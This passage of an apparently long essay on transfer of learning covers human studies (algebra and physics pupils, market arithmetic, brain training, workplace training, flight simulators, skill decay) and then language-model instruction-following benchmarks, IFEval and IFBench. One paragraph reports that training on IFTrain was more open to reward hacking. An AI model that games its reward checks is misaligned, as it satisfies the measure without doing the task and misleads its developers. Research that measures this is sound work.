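Under constant acceleration, speed grows by a fixed amount every second. A racing car that goes from 44 to 55 metres per second in 11 seconds gains 1 metre per second each second. The initial speed corresponds to the first term of an arithmetic sequence, and the acceleration corresponds to the fixed increase between terms. Teachers and textbooks rarely point out this connection.

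Of twelve very able ninth-graders, six studied an algebra chapter on progressions and six studied a physics chapter on acceleration. Each pupil continued until they could solve every problem on a test of the chapter. The next day, each received three problems from the topic they had not studied, presented as a pretest for a new chapter. The algebra pupils used the method they had learned on 13 of their 18 physics problems. The physics pupils used theirs on 2 of their 18 algebra problems, and the same girl did both.

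The recordings of the pupils thinking aloud help explain the difference. The algebra pupils treated the physics problems as the same kind of problem they had already studied. One began by "recalling the arithmetic progression" and put the numbers in. The girl who transferred from physics had to work out the connection step by step. When given a problem about a tree whose diameter grew steadily, she said it was "something like acceleration", decided that the first diameter was like the beginning speed, and acknowledged that she had no proof the formula would work. By her next problem she was calling the first length "the first amount", as if she was starting to form the general idea that the algebra pupils had learned from their chapter.

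Bassok and Holyoak attribute the asymmetry to what pupils learn about when a method applies. Algebra pupils learn that the story in a word problem doesn't matter, and that the equations apply whenever something increases by a constant amount. Physics pupils learn that their equations apply to moving bodies, and every symbol comes with a unit such as metres per second. In later experiments, algebra still carried over when all the training examples were about money, so the chapter didn't need varied examples. The pupils may already have learned from years of word problems to ignore the story. But transfer to physics fell when the physics problems came inside a discussion of motion, which presumably made them look less like algebra.

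The pupils' answers alone would not have revealed any of this. Both groups got 94% of the unfamiliar problems right, because the physics pupils could work them out by slower methods they already knew. On the problem that required a sum, the physics pupils took 3.9 minutes on average, compared with 2.1 for the algebra pupils on the matching physics problem. Each group had only six pupils, so the exact percentages mean little, but an earlier classroom study by the same researchers found a similar asymmetry.

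### Counting the shared rules

Mark Singley and John Anderson, in *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill* (1989), gave Thorndike's idea a more exact form. They described a skill as a set of production rules, each with a condition and an action. The pupils' knowledge in the algebra experiment fits this description easily:

- IF a problem mentions a quantity that grows by a constant amount, THEN try the progression equations.
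- IF a physics problem mentions speed, time and constant acceleration, THEN try the acceleration equations.

The condition in the first rule matches a problem about a train, but the condition in the second does not match a problem about a tree. So even when the mathematics is identical, a rule transfers only if its condition matches the new situation.

Once a researcher has written out the rules for two tasks, the elements are no longer mysterious and anyone can count them. In the simplest version, where all rules take equally long to learn, the expected saving on a new task is

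Predicted transfer = rules shared by both tasks / rules needed for the new task

Suppose task A needs 100 rules, task B needs 40, and they share 30. Someone who knows A already has 75% of what B requires, but someone who knows B has only 30% of what A requires. The formula therefore predicts more transfer from A to B than from B to A, without any extra assumption.

Singley and Anderson tested the account with text editors, the programs people used to correct documents on early computers. Learning one line editor, which shows and changes text by typed commands, saved people nearly all the work of learning another. It also saved a good part of the work of learning a screen editor, where the user moves a cursor around the page, although the keystrokes were mostly different. The account explains this because much of the skill consists of rules for finding the next correction and deciding how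 to make it, which apply in both kinds of editor. The same theory predicts little transfer between different uses of the same knowledge. For example, the rules for writing code differ from the rules for working out what existing code does, so practice in one should help little with the other, even though both rely on the same facts.

The weak point is that researchers have to infer which rules a learner has acquired, and a researcher who writes rules with broad conditions will predict more transfer than one who writes them with narrow conditions. Researchers can check the list of rules for text editing, for example by timing individual steps, but it is much less clear what the rules would be for writing a tactful letter.

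### Market sums and school sums

Laboratory studies mostly test people hours or days after a short lesson. Children who sell goods in Indian markets have practised arithmetic for far longer, with money at stake. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) studied how these children handle school problems and how schoolchildren handle market problems.

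Banerjee and colleagues studied 1,436 working children in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all of the children did complex calculations effectively at work, and the researchers report that the children could also solve hypothetical market problems, so they had learned more than a list of familiar prices. But they did badly on the abstract problems that schools set. Banerjee told MIT News that working children who also attend school "underperform despite being extraordinarily good at mental math".

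Schoolchildren without market jobs were more accurate than working children on simple abstract problems, but only 1% of them could solve an applied market problem that more than a third of the working children got right. They relied on slow written methods, and Banerjee and colleagues found that they could not combine different operations.

This study compared existing groups of children rather than assigning them at random to markets or classrooms, and the groups probably differed in other ways. But a general lack of ability cannot explain why each group did well on one kind of arithmetic and poorly on the other. One would also expect arithmetic skills to transfer, because the sums are the same and only the presentation and the usual method of working differ.

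Obvious differences between the studies may explain why the Indian schoolchildren's results seem to contradict those of Bassok and Holyoak, whose pupils carried abstract algebra over well to new situations. Bassok and Holyoak picked very able pupils, kept them at the chapter until they had mastered it, and tested them on tidy word problems. An abstract method carries over only if the learner has mastered it and recognises when it applies. Many of the Indian schoolchildren may not have met one or both of these conditions.

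### Brain training and the choice of control group

The idea of formal discipline returned in the 2000s as brain training. These programs usually trained working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. In one common exercise, the n-back task, a person watches a stream of letters and responds whenever the current letter matches the one that appeared, say, three steps earlier. As the person improves, the program increases the number of steps. People use working memory to read, do arithmetic and reason, so supporters expected that strengthening it would improve all three.

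People get better at the exercises they practice. Whether studies find that anything else improves depends a good deal on the control group. A passive control group takes the tests twice with no activity in between. An active control group spends the same amount of time as the trained group on another plausible activity, such as quizzes or a version of the exercise that never gets harder. If trained people beat only the passive group, their gain could come from motivation, from expecting to improve, or from getting used to computer tests.

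*Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence or Other Measures of "Far Transfer"* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. Right after training, people did better on other tests of working memory, but they showed no convincing improvement over active control groups in non-verbal reasoning, verbal ability, reading comprehension or arithmetic. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of earlier meta-analyses. After allowing for placebo effects and the tendency of journals to publish positive results, it found that the average far-transfer effect was zero, and so was the true variation around it. If the effects had varied, a few programs could have worked even with an average of zero.

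Jacky Au and colleagues (2015) disagree. In *Improving Fluid Intelligence with Training on Working Memory*, they found a gain of about 0.24 standard deviations on reasoning tests across twenty studies of n-back training in healthy adults, and doubted that the type of control group explained it. Even if they are right, the effect is small and was measured on other tests, not in everyday life. The evidence seems to favour the sceptics, mainly because the gains shrink as the comparisons become fairer.

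### Is unaided problem solving the right test?

In *The Case for the Prosecution* (1993), the intelligence researcher Douglas Detterman argued that most studies fail to find transfer, and that many of the reported successes should not be called transfer. If the experimenter tells people to use the earlier story, they are following an instruction. By this standard, the 92% in Gick and Holyoak's fourth experiment does not count, and the 20% has to be compared with the roughly 8% who would have found the answer anyway. Detterman advised teachers to teach people what they need to know rather than hope they will work it out from something else.

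The light-bulb and algebra experiments seem to count against Detterman, since most people in them transferred what they had learned without a hint. He could answer that a laser is close to an X-ray and that one word problem is much like another, so these are cases of near transfer, which he never denied. Part of the dispute is therefore about where near transfer ends, which no experiment can settle. Still, large unaided effects between very different situations are very hard to find, which supports his position.

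In *Rethinking Transfer* (1999), John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz replied that psychologists had been giving the wrong kind of test. They called the usual method "sequestered problem solving" because it shuts people away like a jury, with no books, no colleagues and no chance to try something and revise it. Outside the laboratory, people who face a new problem can usually look things up and ask questions. Bransford and Schwartz proposed measuring "preparation for future learning", or how well earlier experience helps people learn what the new situation requires.

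One of their examples concerns a plan to protect bald eagles. Fifth-graders and college students both wrote poor plans, but the benefit of the college students' extra education appeared when the researchers asked both groups what they would want to find out. The fifth-graders mostly asked about individual eagles, such as what they eat, while the college students asked about ecosystems and what had caused the decline. The college students were therefore much better placed to learn how to write a good plan.

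A better-controlled example comes from Schwartz and Bransford's experiment in *A Time for Telling* (1998). Some students looked for patterns in simplified data from classic memory experiments and then heard a lecture that explained them. Others summarised a text on the same material and heard the same lecture. A third group analysed the data twice and had no lecture. About a week later, all three groups predicted the results of a new experiment. The students who had analysed the data and heard the lecture did far better than either of the other groups. Those who had no lecture did poorly, so a test of unaided problem solving would have suggested that analysing the data was useless, even though it helped students learn from the lecture.

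Thorndike and Woodworth had already noted in 1901 that training might help a person improve at a second ability faster even if it did not immediately improve that ability. They acknowledged that their own experiments did not measure this. The flight instructors' formulas do, because they count the hours a student still needs in the aircraft. But defenders of Latin or brain training can always misuse the idea by claiming that the benefit will appear later. This claim is credible only if researchers give people something new to learn and the trained group learns it faster than a comparable untrained group.

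## What makes human training carry over to the job, and how long does it last?

Employers who pay for a course want to know whether their staff work differently afterwards, which is a harder test than most laboratory puzzles. Much of the research on this question builds on a 1988 model by Timothy Baldwin and Kevin Ford, whose three inputs are the trainee, the design of the training and the work environment.

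All three inputs affect how much people learn on the course. The trainee's characteristics and the work environment also affect transfer directly. Suppose two new managers learn the same amount from a course on giving criticism. One returns to a boss who asks how the conversations are going, and the other to a boss who thinks such conversations waste time. The model predicts that the first manager will use the training more.

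Baldwin and Ford also distinguished generalisation, which is using what one learned in situations that differ from the training, from maintenance, which is continuing to use it over time. A person can succeed at one and fail at the other. *The State of Transfer of Training Research* (Baldwin, Ford and Blume, 2017) describes a study of foreign-language training in which people scored lower on a standard test as time passed, but their supervisors' ratings of how well they generalised the skill did not fall. The language may have held up better in daily use than on the test, or the ratings may have been too coarse to show a decline.

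### Ability, bosses and the kind of skill

Workplace researchers distinguish closed skills from open ones. A closed skill has one right way to do it, such as entering an order in a computer system. An open skill, such as leadership, leaves room for judgement. By this distinction, leaving the commas out of an email is a closed skill, and writing to a landlord without sounding angry is an open one.

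*Transfer of Training* (Blume, Ford and colleagues, 2010) combined 89 studies to examine what predicts transfer, or whether training carries over to the job. Cognitive ability had the highest correlation with transfer, at 0.37, followed by voluntary participation (0.34), a supportive supervisor (0.31) and a workplace climate that favours using the training (0.27). With a correlation of 0.37, about 62% of trainees in the top half for ability would also be in the top half for transfer, compared with 38% of those in the bottom half for ability. This is useful to know about a large workforce, but it is a poor basis for predicting what one employee will do.

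Some of these correlations are probably too high. Blume and colleagues found that relationships were consistently stronger when the same person supplied both measures on the same occasion. If one questionnaire asks employees whether their boss supports them and whether they use their training, their mood may affect both answers. The problem is common because studies most often measure transfer by asking the trainees themselves, according to QIC-WD's *Training Transfer* (2022), a research summary for child welfare agencies. This casts more doubt on the figure for supervisors than on the one for cognitive ability, which researchers usually measure with a test.

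Most of the predictors mattered more for open skills, such as preparing for a difficult conversation, than for closed ones, such as entering an order in a computer system. This is probably because the system makes everyone enter an order in much the same way, while a manager can choose whether to prepare. The finding suggests that transfer depends more on the person and the workplace when a skill needs judgement, but it doesn't show which kind of skill transfers better.

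The evidence on helping people after a course is less consistent. *The transfer of training* (Grossman and Salas, 2011) lists follow-up, such as feedback and later reviews, among the factors with the strongest support. But QIC-WD reports that Blume and colleagues found no significant relationship between post-training interventions, such as goal setting, and transfer. Baldwin and colleagues call the effects small and note that most studies tried only one intervention at a time. They suggest combining several, including some that change the workplace as well as the trainee.

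### People learn more than they use

In behaviour modelling, a popular method for teaching social and supervisory skills, trainees learn a few key points, watch someone apply them, practise and get feedback. Taylor, Russ-Eft and Chan's 2005 meta-analysis of 117 studies found the largest effects on knowledge and skill, smaller effects on behaviour at work, and still smaller effects on results such as productivity. QIC-WD's *Behavior Modeling Training* describes the effects on knowledge and skill as large and those on job behaviour as modest.

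Taylor and colleagues found more transfer when trainees saw bad examples as well as good ones and made up some of their own practice scenarios. Transfer was also greater when the trainees' superiors had taken the training and when the workplace rewarded people for using it. Knowledge faded with time, but the effects on skills and job behaviour held steady or grew. A plausible reason is that people keep practising the skills they use at work but don't have to recite the key points again.

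Grossman and Salas report that when Arthur, Bennett and colleagues compared learning with later behaviour in *Effectiveness of Training in Organizations* (2003), the effects fell substantially. The paper's overall averages don't show this gap between learning and use, at 0.63 standard deviations for learning and 0.62 for behaviour at work. However, the first average came from 234 results and the second from 122, so they describe different collections of courses. Employers who measure behaviour at work may also run better training, which would raise the second average.

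### Does only 10% of training transfer?

The popular claim of a much higher loss, 90%, seems to come from a 1982 article by David Georgenson, who mentioned 10% transfer only as the kind of estimate that readers might have heard from a training director. Grossman and Salas cite the article in their review when they repeat the estimate that only 10% of spending on training transfers to the job. Robert Fitzpatrick concluded in 2001 that Georgenson had no study or data behind the figure. Harry Cloke (2026), writing for Growth Engineering, a company that sells training software, agrees and calls the figure made up.

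The meaning of the number has also changed as people have repeated it. Georgenson wrote about the share of classroom content that changes behaviour, Grossman and Salas wrote about money, and many others wrote about training in general. Georgenson didn't measure any of these quantities.

Cloke prefers a survey by Alan Saks and Monica Belcourt, who asked training professionals at 150 organisations how much employees still applied from their training. The average estimates were 62% immediately afterwards, 44% after six months and 34% after a year. These are guesses by people who had reason to think well of their own courses, so the steady decline is perhaps more believable than any of the three percentages. Barnett and Ceci's objection to a single effect size for far transfer also applies to a single percentage for all training.

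### Practice that goes badly can teach more

In *New Conceptualizations of Practice* (1992), Richard Schmidt and Robert Bjork argued that conditions that speed up improvement during training can weaken retention and transfer, so trainers' natural preference for quick improvement can mislead them. They discussed three changes that often make practice harder but later performance better: mixing several tasks instead of finishing one before starting the next, giving feedback less often, and varying the task itself.

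In one of their examples of varied practice, eight-year-olds threw beanbags at a target. Some practised only from three feet away, and others practised from two feet and four feet. When everyone threw from three feet, the children who had never practised at that distance were more accurate. Schmidt and Bjork explain results like this by arguing that practice should exercise the processes that the later task needs. A child who always throws from one spot can repeat the last throw with a small correction, but a child whose distance keeps changing has to work out the force each time, and so gets more practice at relating force to distance.

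Hall, Domingues and Cavazos (1994) tested mixed practice on thirty college baseball players. Two groups had twelve extra batting sessions over six weeks. Each session had 15 fastballs, 15 curveballs and 15 change-ups, which are slower pitches that look like fastballs. One group faced all the pitches of one type before moving on to the next, and the other faced the three types in random order. A third group had no extra practice. Everyone then took a test of 45 pitches in random order.

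| Extra practice | Improvement in hitting from first test to last |
|---|---|
| Pitches in random order | 57% |
| Pitches in blocks | 25% |
| None | 6% |

Baldwin and colleagues report that the players who practiced in blocks got more hits during practice, so a coach who watched only those sessions would have chosen the worse method. The random group also did better on a second test with the pitches in blocks, so its advantage wasn't just familiarity with the first test's format. Baldwin and colleagues write that the benefit appeared in actual games, but Hall and colleagues tested the players with more batting practice. The experiment therefore shows transfer to a task more like the training than games are.

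The benefit of mixed practice seems to shrink outside the laboratory. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Frank Brady put its advantage at 0.57 standard deviations in basic research and 0.19 in applied settings such as sports lessons. Real lessons vary somewhat even when a teacher doesn't plan it, and beginners may need some repetition before they can benefit from mixed practice. Schmidt and Bjork's warning about measurement applies whatever the size of this effect, because if performance in training and performance later can sometimes move in opposite directions, a trainer has to measure both.

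The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a report on human performance, notes that good performance in training may come from rote memory or from cues specific to the training procedure. Many trainers never see their trainees at work, and those trainers tend to assume that whatever raises scores on the course will also help on the job. A developer who judges templated training by IFEval alone makes the same assumption. Learners can't easily correct the mistake either, since they usually prefer blocked practice and believe they learn more from it.

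### How realistic does a simulator have to be?

Thorndike's theory of identical elements suggests that training should copy the job as closely as possible. Flight simulators are a good way to test this, because added realism costs money and researchers can find out whether it saves training time in the aircraft.

Very little realism can be enough when the task is a fixed procedure. In 1970 Wallace Prophet and Alton Boyd compared ways of teaching US Army pilots the cockpit procedures of the Mohawk, a twin-engined observation aircraft. Pilots who practised in a cheap mock-up made of plywood and photographs performed the procedures in the aircraft about as well as pilots who practised in an expensive training device. To learn which switch comes next, pilots need to see the switches in the right places and go through the steps in the right order, and the mock-up allowed both. Working dials evidently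 added little.

Learning to fly the aircraft requires more from a simulator, because a pilot who is learning to land has to see how the runway changes shape during the approach and how the view responds to the controls. A simulator that responded differently from the aircraft could even teach the wrong movement, which is called negative transfer. The value of physical motion, one of the most expensive features, is less certain. In a 1992 meta-analysis of 26 experiments, Robert Hays and colleagues found that jet pilots who used a simulator as well as an aircraft did better than those who trained only in an aircraft, but that moving the simulator added little. Joost de Winter and colleagues found a benefit from motion when they combined 24 experiments in 2012. It was clearest for people with no flying experience on tasks where motion signals a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. It was weaker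 for experienced pilots practising manoeuvres they had started themselves, since they already knew why the aircraft was moving.

These results suggest that training should reproduce both the information people use to decide what to do and the way the task responds to their actions. A feature can make a simulator feel much more like an aircraft without giving the pilot any information the task requires.

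Some parts of a job are hard to reproduce in training. *Transfer of Training and Knowledge Management*, a review for teachers of writing, describes a study by Herold and colleagues that followed novice pilots from a simulator to the cockpit. Emotional stability, meaning a low tendency to anxiety, made no apparent difference to performance in the simulator, but it did in the air. Pilots who did well in early training and were emotionally stable needed 9.4 fewer hours (17%) to get their licence. Equally successful but more anxious pilots did only a little better than those who had struggled in the simulator. The study was about personality and did not vary the simulator's realism, but the pilots were probably affected by the lack of real danger in the simulator, which gave them no practice at flying while frightened.

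No course can include everything that might happen on the job. Reder and Klatzky (1994) reviewed whether training must imitate the setting in which people will use it, and concluded that skills can generalise to a variety of contexts with appropriate training. They thought that failures of transfer attract more attention because they are more surprising. So a simple copy of the right steps may be enough to teach a closed skill, while practice in several different situations probably helps more with an open skill than practice in one very realistic situation.

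### What people lose when they stop practising

An earlier meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), combined 189 results from 53 articles on how well people keep skills they don't use. The loss was close to zero immediately after training, but reached 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person would by then perform worse than about 92% of people who had just finished the training. This does not mean that people had forgotten 92% of what they learned.

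People also kept physical skills better than cognitive ones, and tasks that rewarded speed better than tasks that required accuracy. They lost less when the later test resembled the original training. Part of what looks like forgetting may therefore be a failure to transfer to a different test. Similarly, people in Catrambone and Holyoak's experiments could often use the old stories once somebody reminded them.

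These figures describe skills that people had stopped using, so they don't contradict Taylor and colleagues, who found that effects on job behaviour held up. Whether people keep practising depends partly on their first attempts. Baldwin and colleagues describe a study by Huang, Ford and Ryan, who surveyed people six times after training in statistics. Those who were more confident at the end of the course used the methods more at first, but motivation predicted whether use rose or fell afterwards. An average decline can therefore include some people who gave up quickly and others who used the training more and more.

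### Twenty years after ten sessions

The longest-running evidence comes from ACTIVE (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly), an American trial that recruited 2,802 people aged 65 or over in 1998 and 1999. Researchers randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or speed of processing, or to a control group with no training. In speed training, participants had to find visual information on a computer screen in less and less time as the tasks became more complex. Each course had ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five to six weeks. Some participants had booster sessions 11 and 35 months after the course.

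At first the trial showed the usual near transfer. Each group improved at the ability it had trained, but no benefit appeared on tests of everyday tasks over the first two years. After ten years, the speed group still had an advantage of 0.66 standard deviations on speed tests, and the reasoning group had an advantage of 0.23 on reasoning tests. The memory group's advantage had disappeared. All three groups reported less difficulty with daily activities, such as preparing meals and managing money, than the control group. But the control group knew they had received no training, which may have influenced their answers.

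The latest follow-up, *Impact of Cognitive Training on Claims-Based Diagnosed Dementia Over 20 Years* (Coe and colleagues, 2026), used claims to Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, to see which participants were later diagnosed with dementia. According to EMJ's *20-Year Study*, a medical news report, the analysis covered 2,021 people and found a significant reduction in diagnoses only among those who had speed training and at least one booster session. Of that group, 40% were diagnosed, compared with 49% of the control group. The hazard ratio was 0.75, so their rate of new diagnoses at any given time was about 25% lower (95% confidence interval, 5% to 41% lower).

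This result is hard to reconcile with the meta-analyses that found no far transfer from brain training, but the study's random assignment and long follow-up make it hard to dismiss. *Effects of Computerized Cognitive Training on Vesicular Acetylcholine Transporter Levels*, a report on a later trial of brain-training exercises, cites another favourable result, that speed training reduced at-fault car crashes by 48%.

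There are reasons for caution, though. *Chronic pain and subjective memory problems are dynamic risk factors*, another study of the ACTIVE participants, reports that researchers offered boosters to a random subset of people who had completed at least eight of the ten sessions. The control group had no attendance requirement, and people who attend nearly every session may be healthier or more determined than average. But the requirement also applied to the memory and reasoning groups, which showed no significant reduction, so good attendance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Chance is harder to rule out, because the researchers compared several groups and only one showed a clear benefit.

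Even if speed training does delay dementia, it may do so by protecting the brain rather than by teaching a skill that people carry into other tasks. The result is also limited evidence of how long the effects of a short course last, because the people who benefited had booster training one to three years later. Those who had only the original speed training showed no significant reduction in dementia.

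## Do trained models obey constraints they have never seen?

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test whether trained models can obey unfamiliar constraints or only the kinds they have practised. For example, a model trained to count keywords might or might not be able to use only words with a prime number of letters. IFBench has 58 constraint templates that go beyond IFEval's list, in seven groups: count, ratio, words, sentence, format, copy and custom. One template requires every Nth word to be in French, another requires an emoji at the end of every sentence, and a third requires two statements for each question. The team took some ideas from language model users outside the team and wrote other constraints to cover basic skills. They kept only verifiable constraints and deliberately included hard ones.

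Most of the 300 prompts attach one or two of these constraints to a request from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The requests came from an unreleased part of WildChat, so models should not have trained on them, and people checked that each constraint made sense with its request. The prompts in the custom group are instead complete tasks written for the test, such as counting from 10 to 50 and printing only the multiples of 7.

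For training, the team wrote a separate set of 29 templates called IFTrain, which covers basic operations such as copying, counting and formatting. With IFEval's 25, they had 54 templates to train on. The reward is the sum of checks described earlier, so an answer that satisfies four of its five constraints still gets most of the reward. The table shows the results for the eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3, starting from the version already trained with SFT and DPO.

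| Test | Before | After | Gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1% | 92.2% | 11.1 points | 59% |
| IFBench | 25.5% | 44.6% | 19.1 points | 26% |

In their introduction, Pyatkin and colleagues give slightly different figures, a rise from 82.4% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 28.9% to 45.9% on IFBench. The starting scores are from the finished Tülu 3, which had a further stage of reinforcement learning. The 45.9% may be a mistake, since in their tables that is the score of another trained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

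The trained model answers about 57 more of the 300 IFBench prompts correctly, which is far too many to be luck, but it still fails more than half of them. Its score rose by 19.1 points on IFBench, where the constraints are unfamiliar, and by 11.1 points on IFEval, where they are familiar. The ratio of these gains, about 1.7, exaggerates transfer because the model had much less room to improve on IFEval. The ratio of the shares of failures removed is 0.44.

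### How unfamiliar are the unfamiliar constraints?

None of IFBench's templates is supposed to appear in the training set, but some come very close.

| Template in IFTrain | Template in IFBench |
|---|---|
| A keyword as the mth word of the nth sentence | The same |
| One palindrome | At least ten palindromes of five or more characters |
| One keyword once and another twice | Four keywords, used once, twice, three times and five times |
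| Copy the text between two character positions | Copy the text between two word positions |
| Repeat the request unchanged | Repeat the request with its first word changed |

The first pair is on step 1 of the ladder, the same template with new values. The others are on step 3, new templates in a known category. IFBench therefore mixes constraints at different distances, so it helps to look at the scores for separate groups of constraints.

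| Group in IFBench | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 45.3% | 53.1% |
| Format | 35.2% | 64.3% |
| Words | 7.0% | 48.1% |
| Sentence | 13.3% | 36.7% |

The words group improved most, but about half of its 13 templates closely resemble templates in IFTrain. Pyatkin and colleagues don't give scores for single templates, so this overlap could account for much of the gain. The format group is better evidence of transfer. It includes brackets nested five deep and quotations inside quotations, which have fewer obvious counterparts in the training set, and its score still rose by 29 points. Counting improved least, although IFTrain contains many counting constraints, perhaps because a model has to recognise pronouns or conjunctions before it can count them.

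So the training carries over to some constraints that the model never practised. The score could have risen because the model became more careful or because it just learned to put rules first. A judging model rated its answers to the underlying requests lower after training than before. Goldstein and colleagues also found that training on IFTrain was more open to reward hacking than training on their own data. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), a corrected method won 1,065 of 1,500 comparisons with the original on IFBench prompts.

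### Changing what the model practises

Pyatkin and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that change one part of the training to measure its effect. The smallest change, step 1, was to the numbers in a template. For the constraint "at most N sentences", they trained one model on limits from 20 to 40 and tested it on limits from 1 to 20. Models trained on separate ranges like this consistently scored lower on IFEval than those trained on the same range as the test. A wider range that included the test's values worked as well as the same range and often better. Training with a limit of thirty sentences evidently does not fully teach a model to obey a limit of five, perhaps partly because most answers have fewer than thirty sentences anyway, so the model can pass the check without learning anything.

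Another ablation tests step 4 by leaving a whole category of constraints out of training. Leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score the most, while leaving out changes of case or the category that IFEval calls detectable format barely changed it. The small drops may not show transfer, because the model was already good at those two categories. Before any of this training, it satisfied 94.2% of the format constraints and 82.9% of the case constraints, compared with 79.3% for keywords and 68.6% for length. The overall score also averages over every category, so it can hide a loss in one. The results show more clearly that practice with other categories could not replace practice with length and keywords.

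In a third set of runs, the training data contained all of IFTrain and 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's templates. IFEval is mostly on steps 3 and 4 for the model trained on five of its templates, and on steps 1 and 2 for the model trained on all 25, which had the highest IFEval score. IFBench stays mostly on steps 3 and 4 for all of these models. IFBench scores depended less on how many IFEval templates the model had seen, though a larger and more varied set did help.

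The number of constraints in each training prompt affected results on both tests, and therefore on steps 1 to 4. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt gave better results than training with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. The experiment doesn't show whether the model improved because the practice was harder, as the baseball players did, or because each prompt gave it more constraints to learn from.

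### Changing how the model learns

DPO and GRPO can use the same prompts and checks, so comparing them shows whether the training method affects transfer. IFEval covers steps 1 and 2, and IFBench covers steps 3 and 4.

| Starting model | Further training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after SFT | None | 72.8% | 20.7% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | DPO | 76.9% | 25.2% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | GRPO | 85.8% | 28.6% |
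| Tülu 3 after SFT and DPO | None | 81.1% | 25.5% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT and DPO | DPO | 79.7% | 29.3% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT and DPO | GRPO | 89.7% | 30.6% |

In the last two rows, GRPO leads DPO by ten points on IFEval but by only 1.3 on IFBench, or about four prompts. The extra round of DPO slightly lowered the IFEval score while raising the IFBench score. Much of GRPO's advantage over DPO therefore seems to be skill with familiar templates.

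The final model began from the same version of Tülu 3 as the model in the last row. It scored only 2.5 points higher on IFEval (92.2%) but 14 points higher on IFBench (44.6%). Pyatkin and colleagues label the scores in the DPO comparison as strict but don't label the final model's, so a difference in scoring may explain part of the gap. The choice of prompts may also have contributed, since the DPO comparison used only prompts that existing models had already solved, and these were mostly easy. Either way, two models with nearly the same IFEval score can differ a great deal on constraints that neither has seen.

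Starting from a base model gave the opposite pattern to what one might expect.

| Model family | From base: IFEval | From base: IFBench | From instruction-tuned: IFEval | From instruction-tuned: IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (tuned version: Tülu 3 after DPO) | 88.2% | 54.1% | 92.2% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 87.8% | 53.7% | 89.1% | 45.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 70.4% | 46.6% | 74.5% | 44.6% |

In all three families, the model trained from base did worse on IFEval and better on IFBench than the one trained from an instruction-tuned model. But the base models also used a prompt format that made them write out their reasoning before answering, and they had a limit of 10,240 tokens instead of 2,048. Pyatkin and colleagues credit the reasoning for the better transfer. This is plausible, since planning and checking should matter more when the model has no practised response to a constraint. But separating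 the effect of the reasoning from that of the starting point would require a run that gave the instruction-tuned models the same format and token limit.

The last ablation reached step 5, a constraint stated in a later turn. The user makes a request, the model answers, and the user then asks for a rewrite that satisfies a constraint. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Training data | IFEval constraints, first turn | IFBench constraints, first turn | IFEval constraints, later turn | IFBench constraints, later turn |
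|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 89.1% | 45.9% | 85.2% | 71.7% |
| Multi-turn | 81.5% | 34.7% | 90.2% | 68.6% |
| A mix | 86.6% | 54.8% | 89.5% | 72.9% |

On the multi-turn version of IFBench, this model did slightly better when trained only on single turns than with multi-turn training (71.7% against 68.6%), although Pyatkin and colleagues write that multi-turn training mostly improved results there. For the base version of Qwen2.5, the two scores were equal, at 50.0%. Practice with constraints in the first message therefore seems to have been as useful for later turns as practice in later turns. But without a score from before the training, we can't tell how much of the 71.7% the training produced. Practice in later turns was less useful for the first message, where a model trained only on later turns scored 11 points lower on unfamiliar constraints.

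This experiment is also an easier version of step 5, because the constraint is in the latest message and the model has a finished draft to revise. The experiment doesn't test whether the model still follows a rule several messages later, which is what the tenant who asks for no commas "from now on" needs.

### Is the gap between the two tests a sign of overfitting?

In 2025 many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, while GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning that they learned its particular constraints instead of how to follow constraints in general. But IFBench's constraints are harder as well as newer, which could explain some of the gap. A careful person could easily write an email without commas but would struggle, even with practice, to write one where every word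 has a prime number of letters.

IFEval's history suggests that difficulty explains a good part of the gap. When IFEval was new in 2023, nobody could have modeled training data on it, yet GPT-4 met every constraint on 77% of its prompts. Stronger models did far worse on IFBench when it was new two years later. If novelty alone caused low scores, GPT-4 should have done badly on IFEval too. This argument isn't conclusive, because developers had probably trained GPT-4 on ordinary requests about length and format. Even so, the gap alone is weak evidence of overfitting.

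The ablations that change only the training and keep the test the same are more informative. When the researchers moved the training values away from the test values, scores on IFEval fell even though its prompts were no harder. When they added more of IFEval's templates to the training data, scores on the same test rose. Removing a category from training tests the same thing, but the result is less clear because the scores started high. These experiments show that familiarity matters even when difficulty is constant. They do not show how much of the gap on IFBench it explains, and they used a single eight-billion-parameter model. The comparisons of DPO with GRPO and of base with instruction-tuned models can't separate familiarity from difficulty, because each changes how well the model learns as well as what is familiar to it.

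A direct test, which Pyatkin and colleagues did not run, would be to train one copy of a model on IFBench's own 58 templates, with new requests and new values, and another copy on IFTrain and IFEval as before. Suppose the first copy reached 90% on IFBench and the second stayed at 45%. Then 45 points of the second copy's 55-point shortfall would come from unfamiliarity, and the other 10 from difficulty that practice could not remove. If the first copy reached only 55%, difficulty would be the main explanation.

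Tülu 3's scores rose on both tests, so "incomplete transfer" describes the result better than "overfitting". The claim of overfitting could still be true of the commercial models, but their developers don't publish enough about the training data for outsiders to check.

### Training on constraints that a program cannot check

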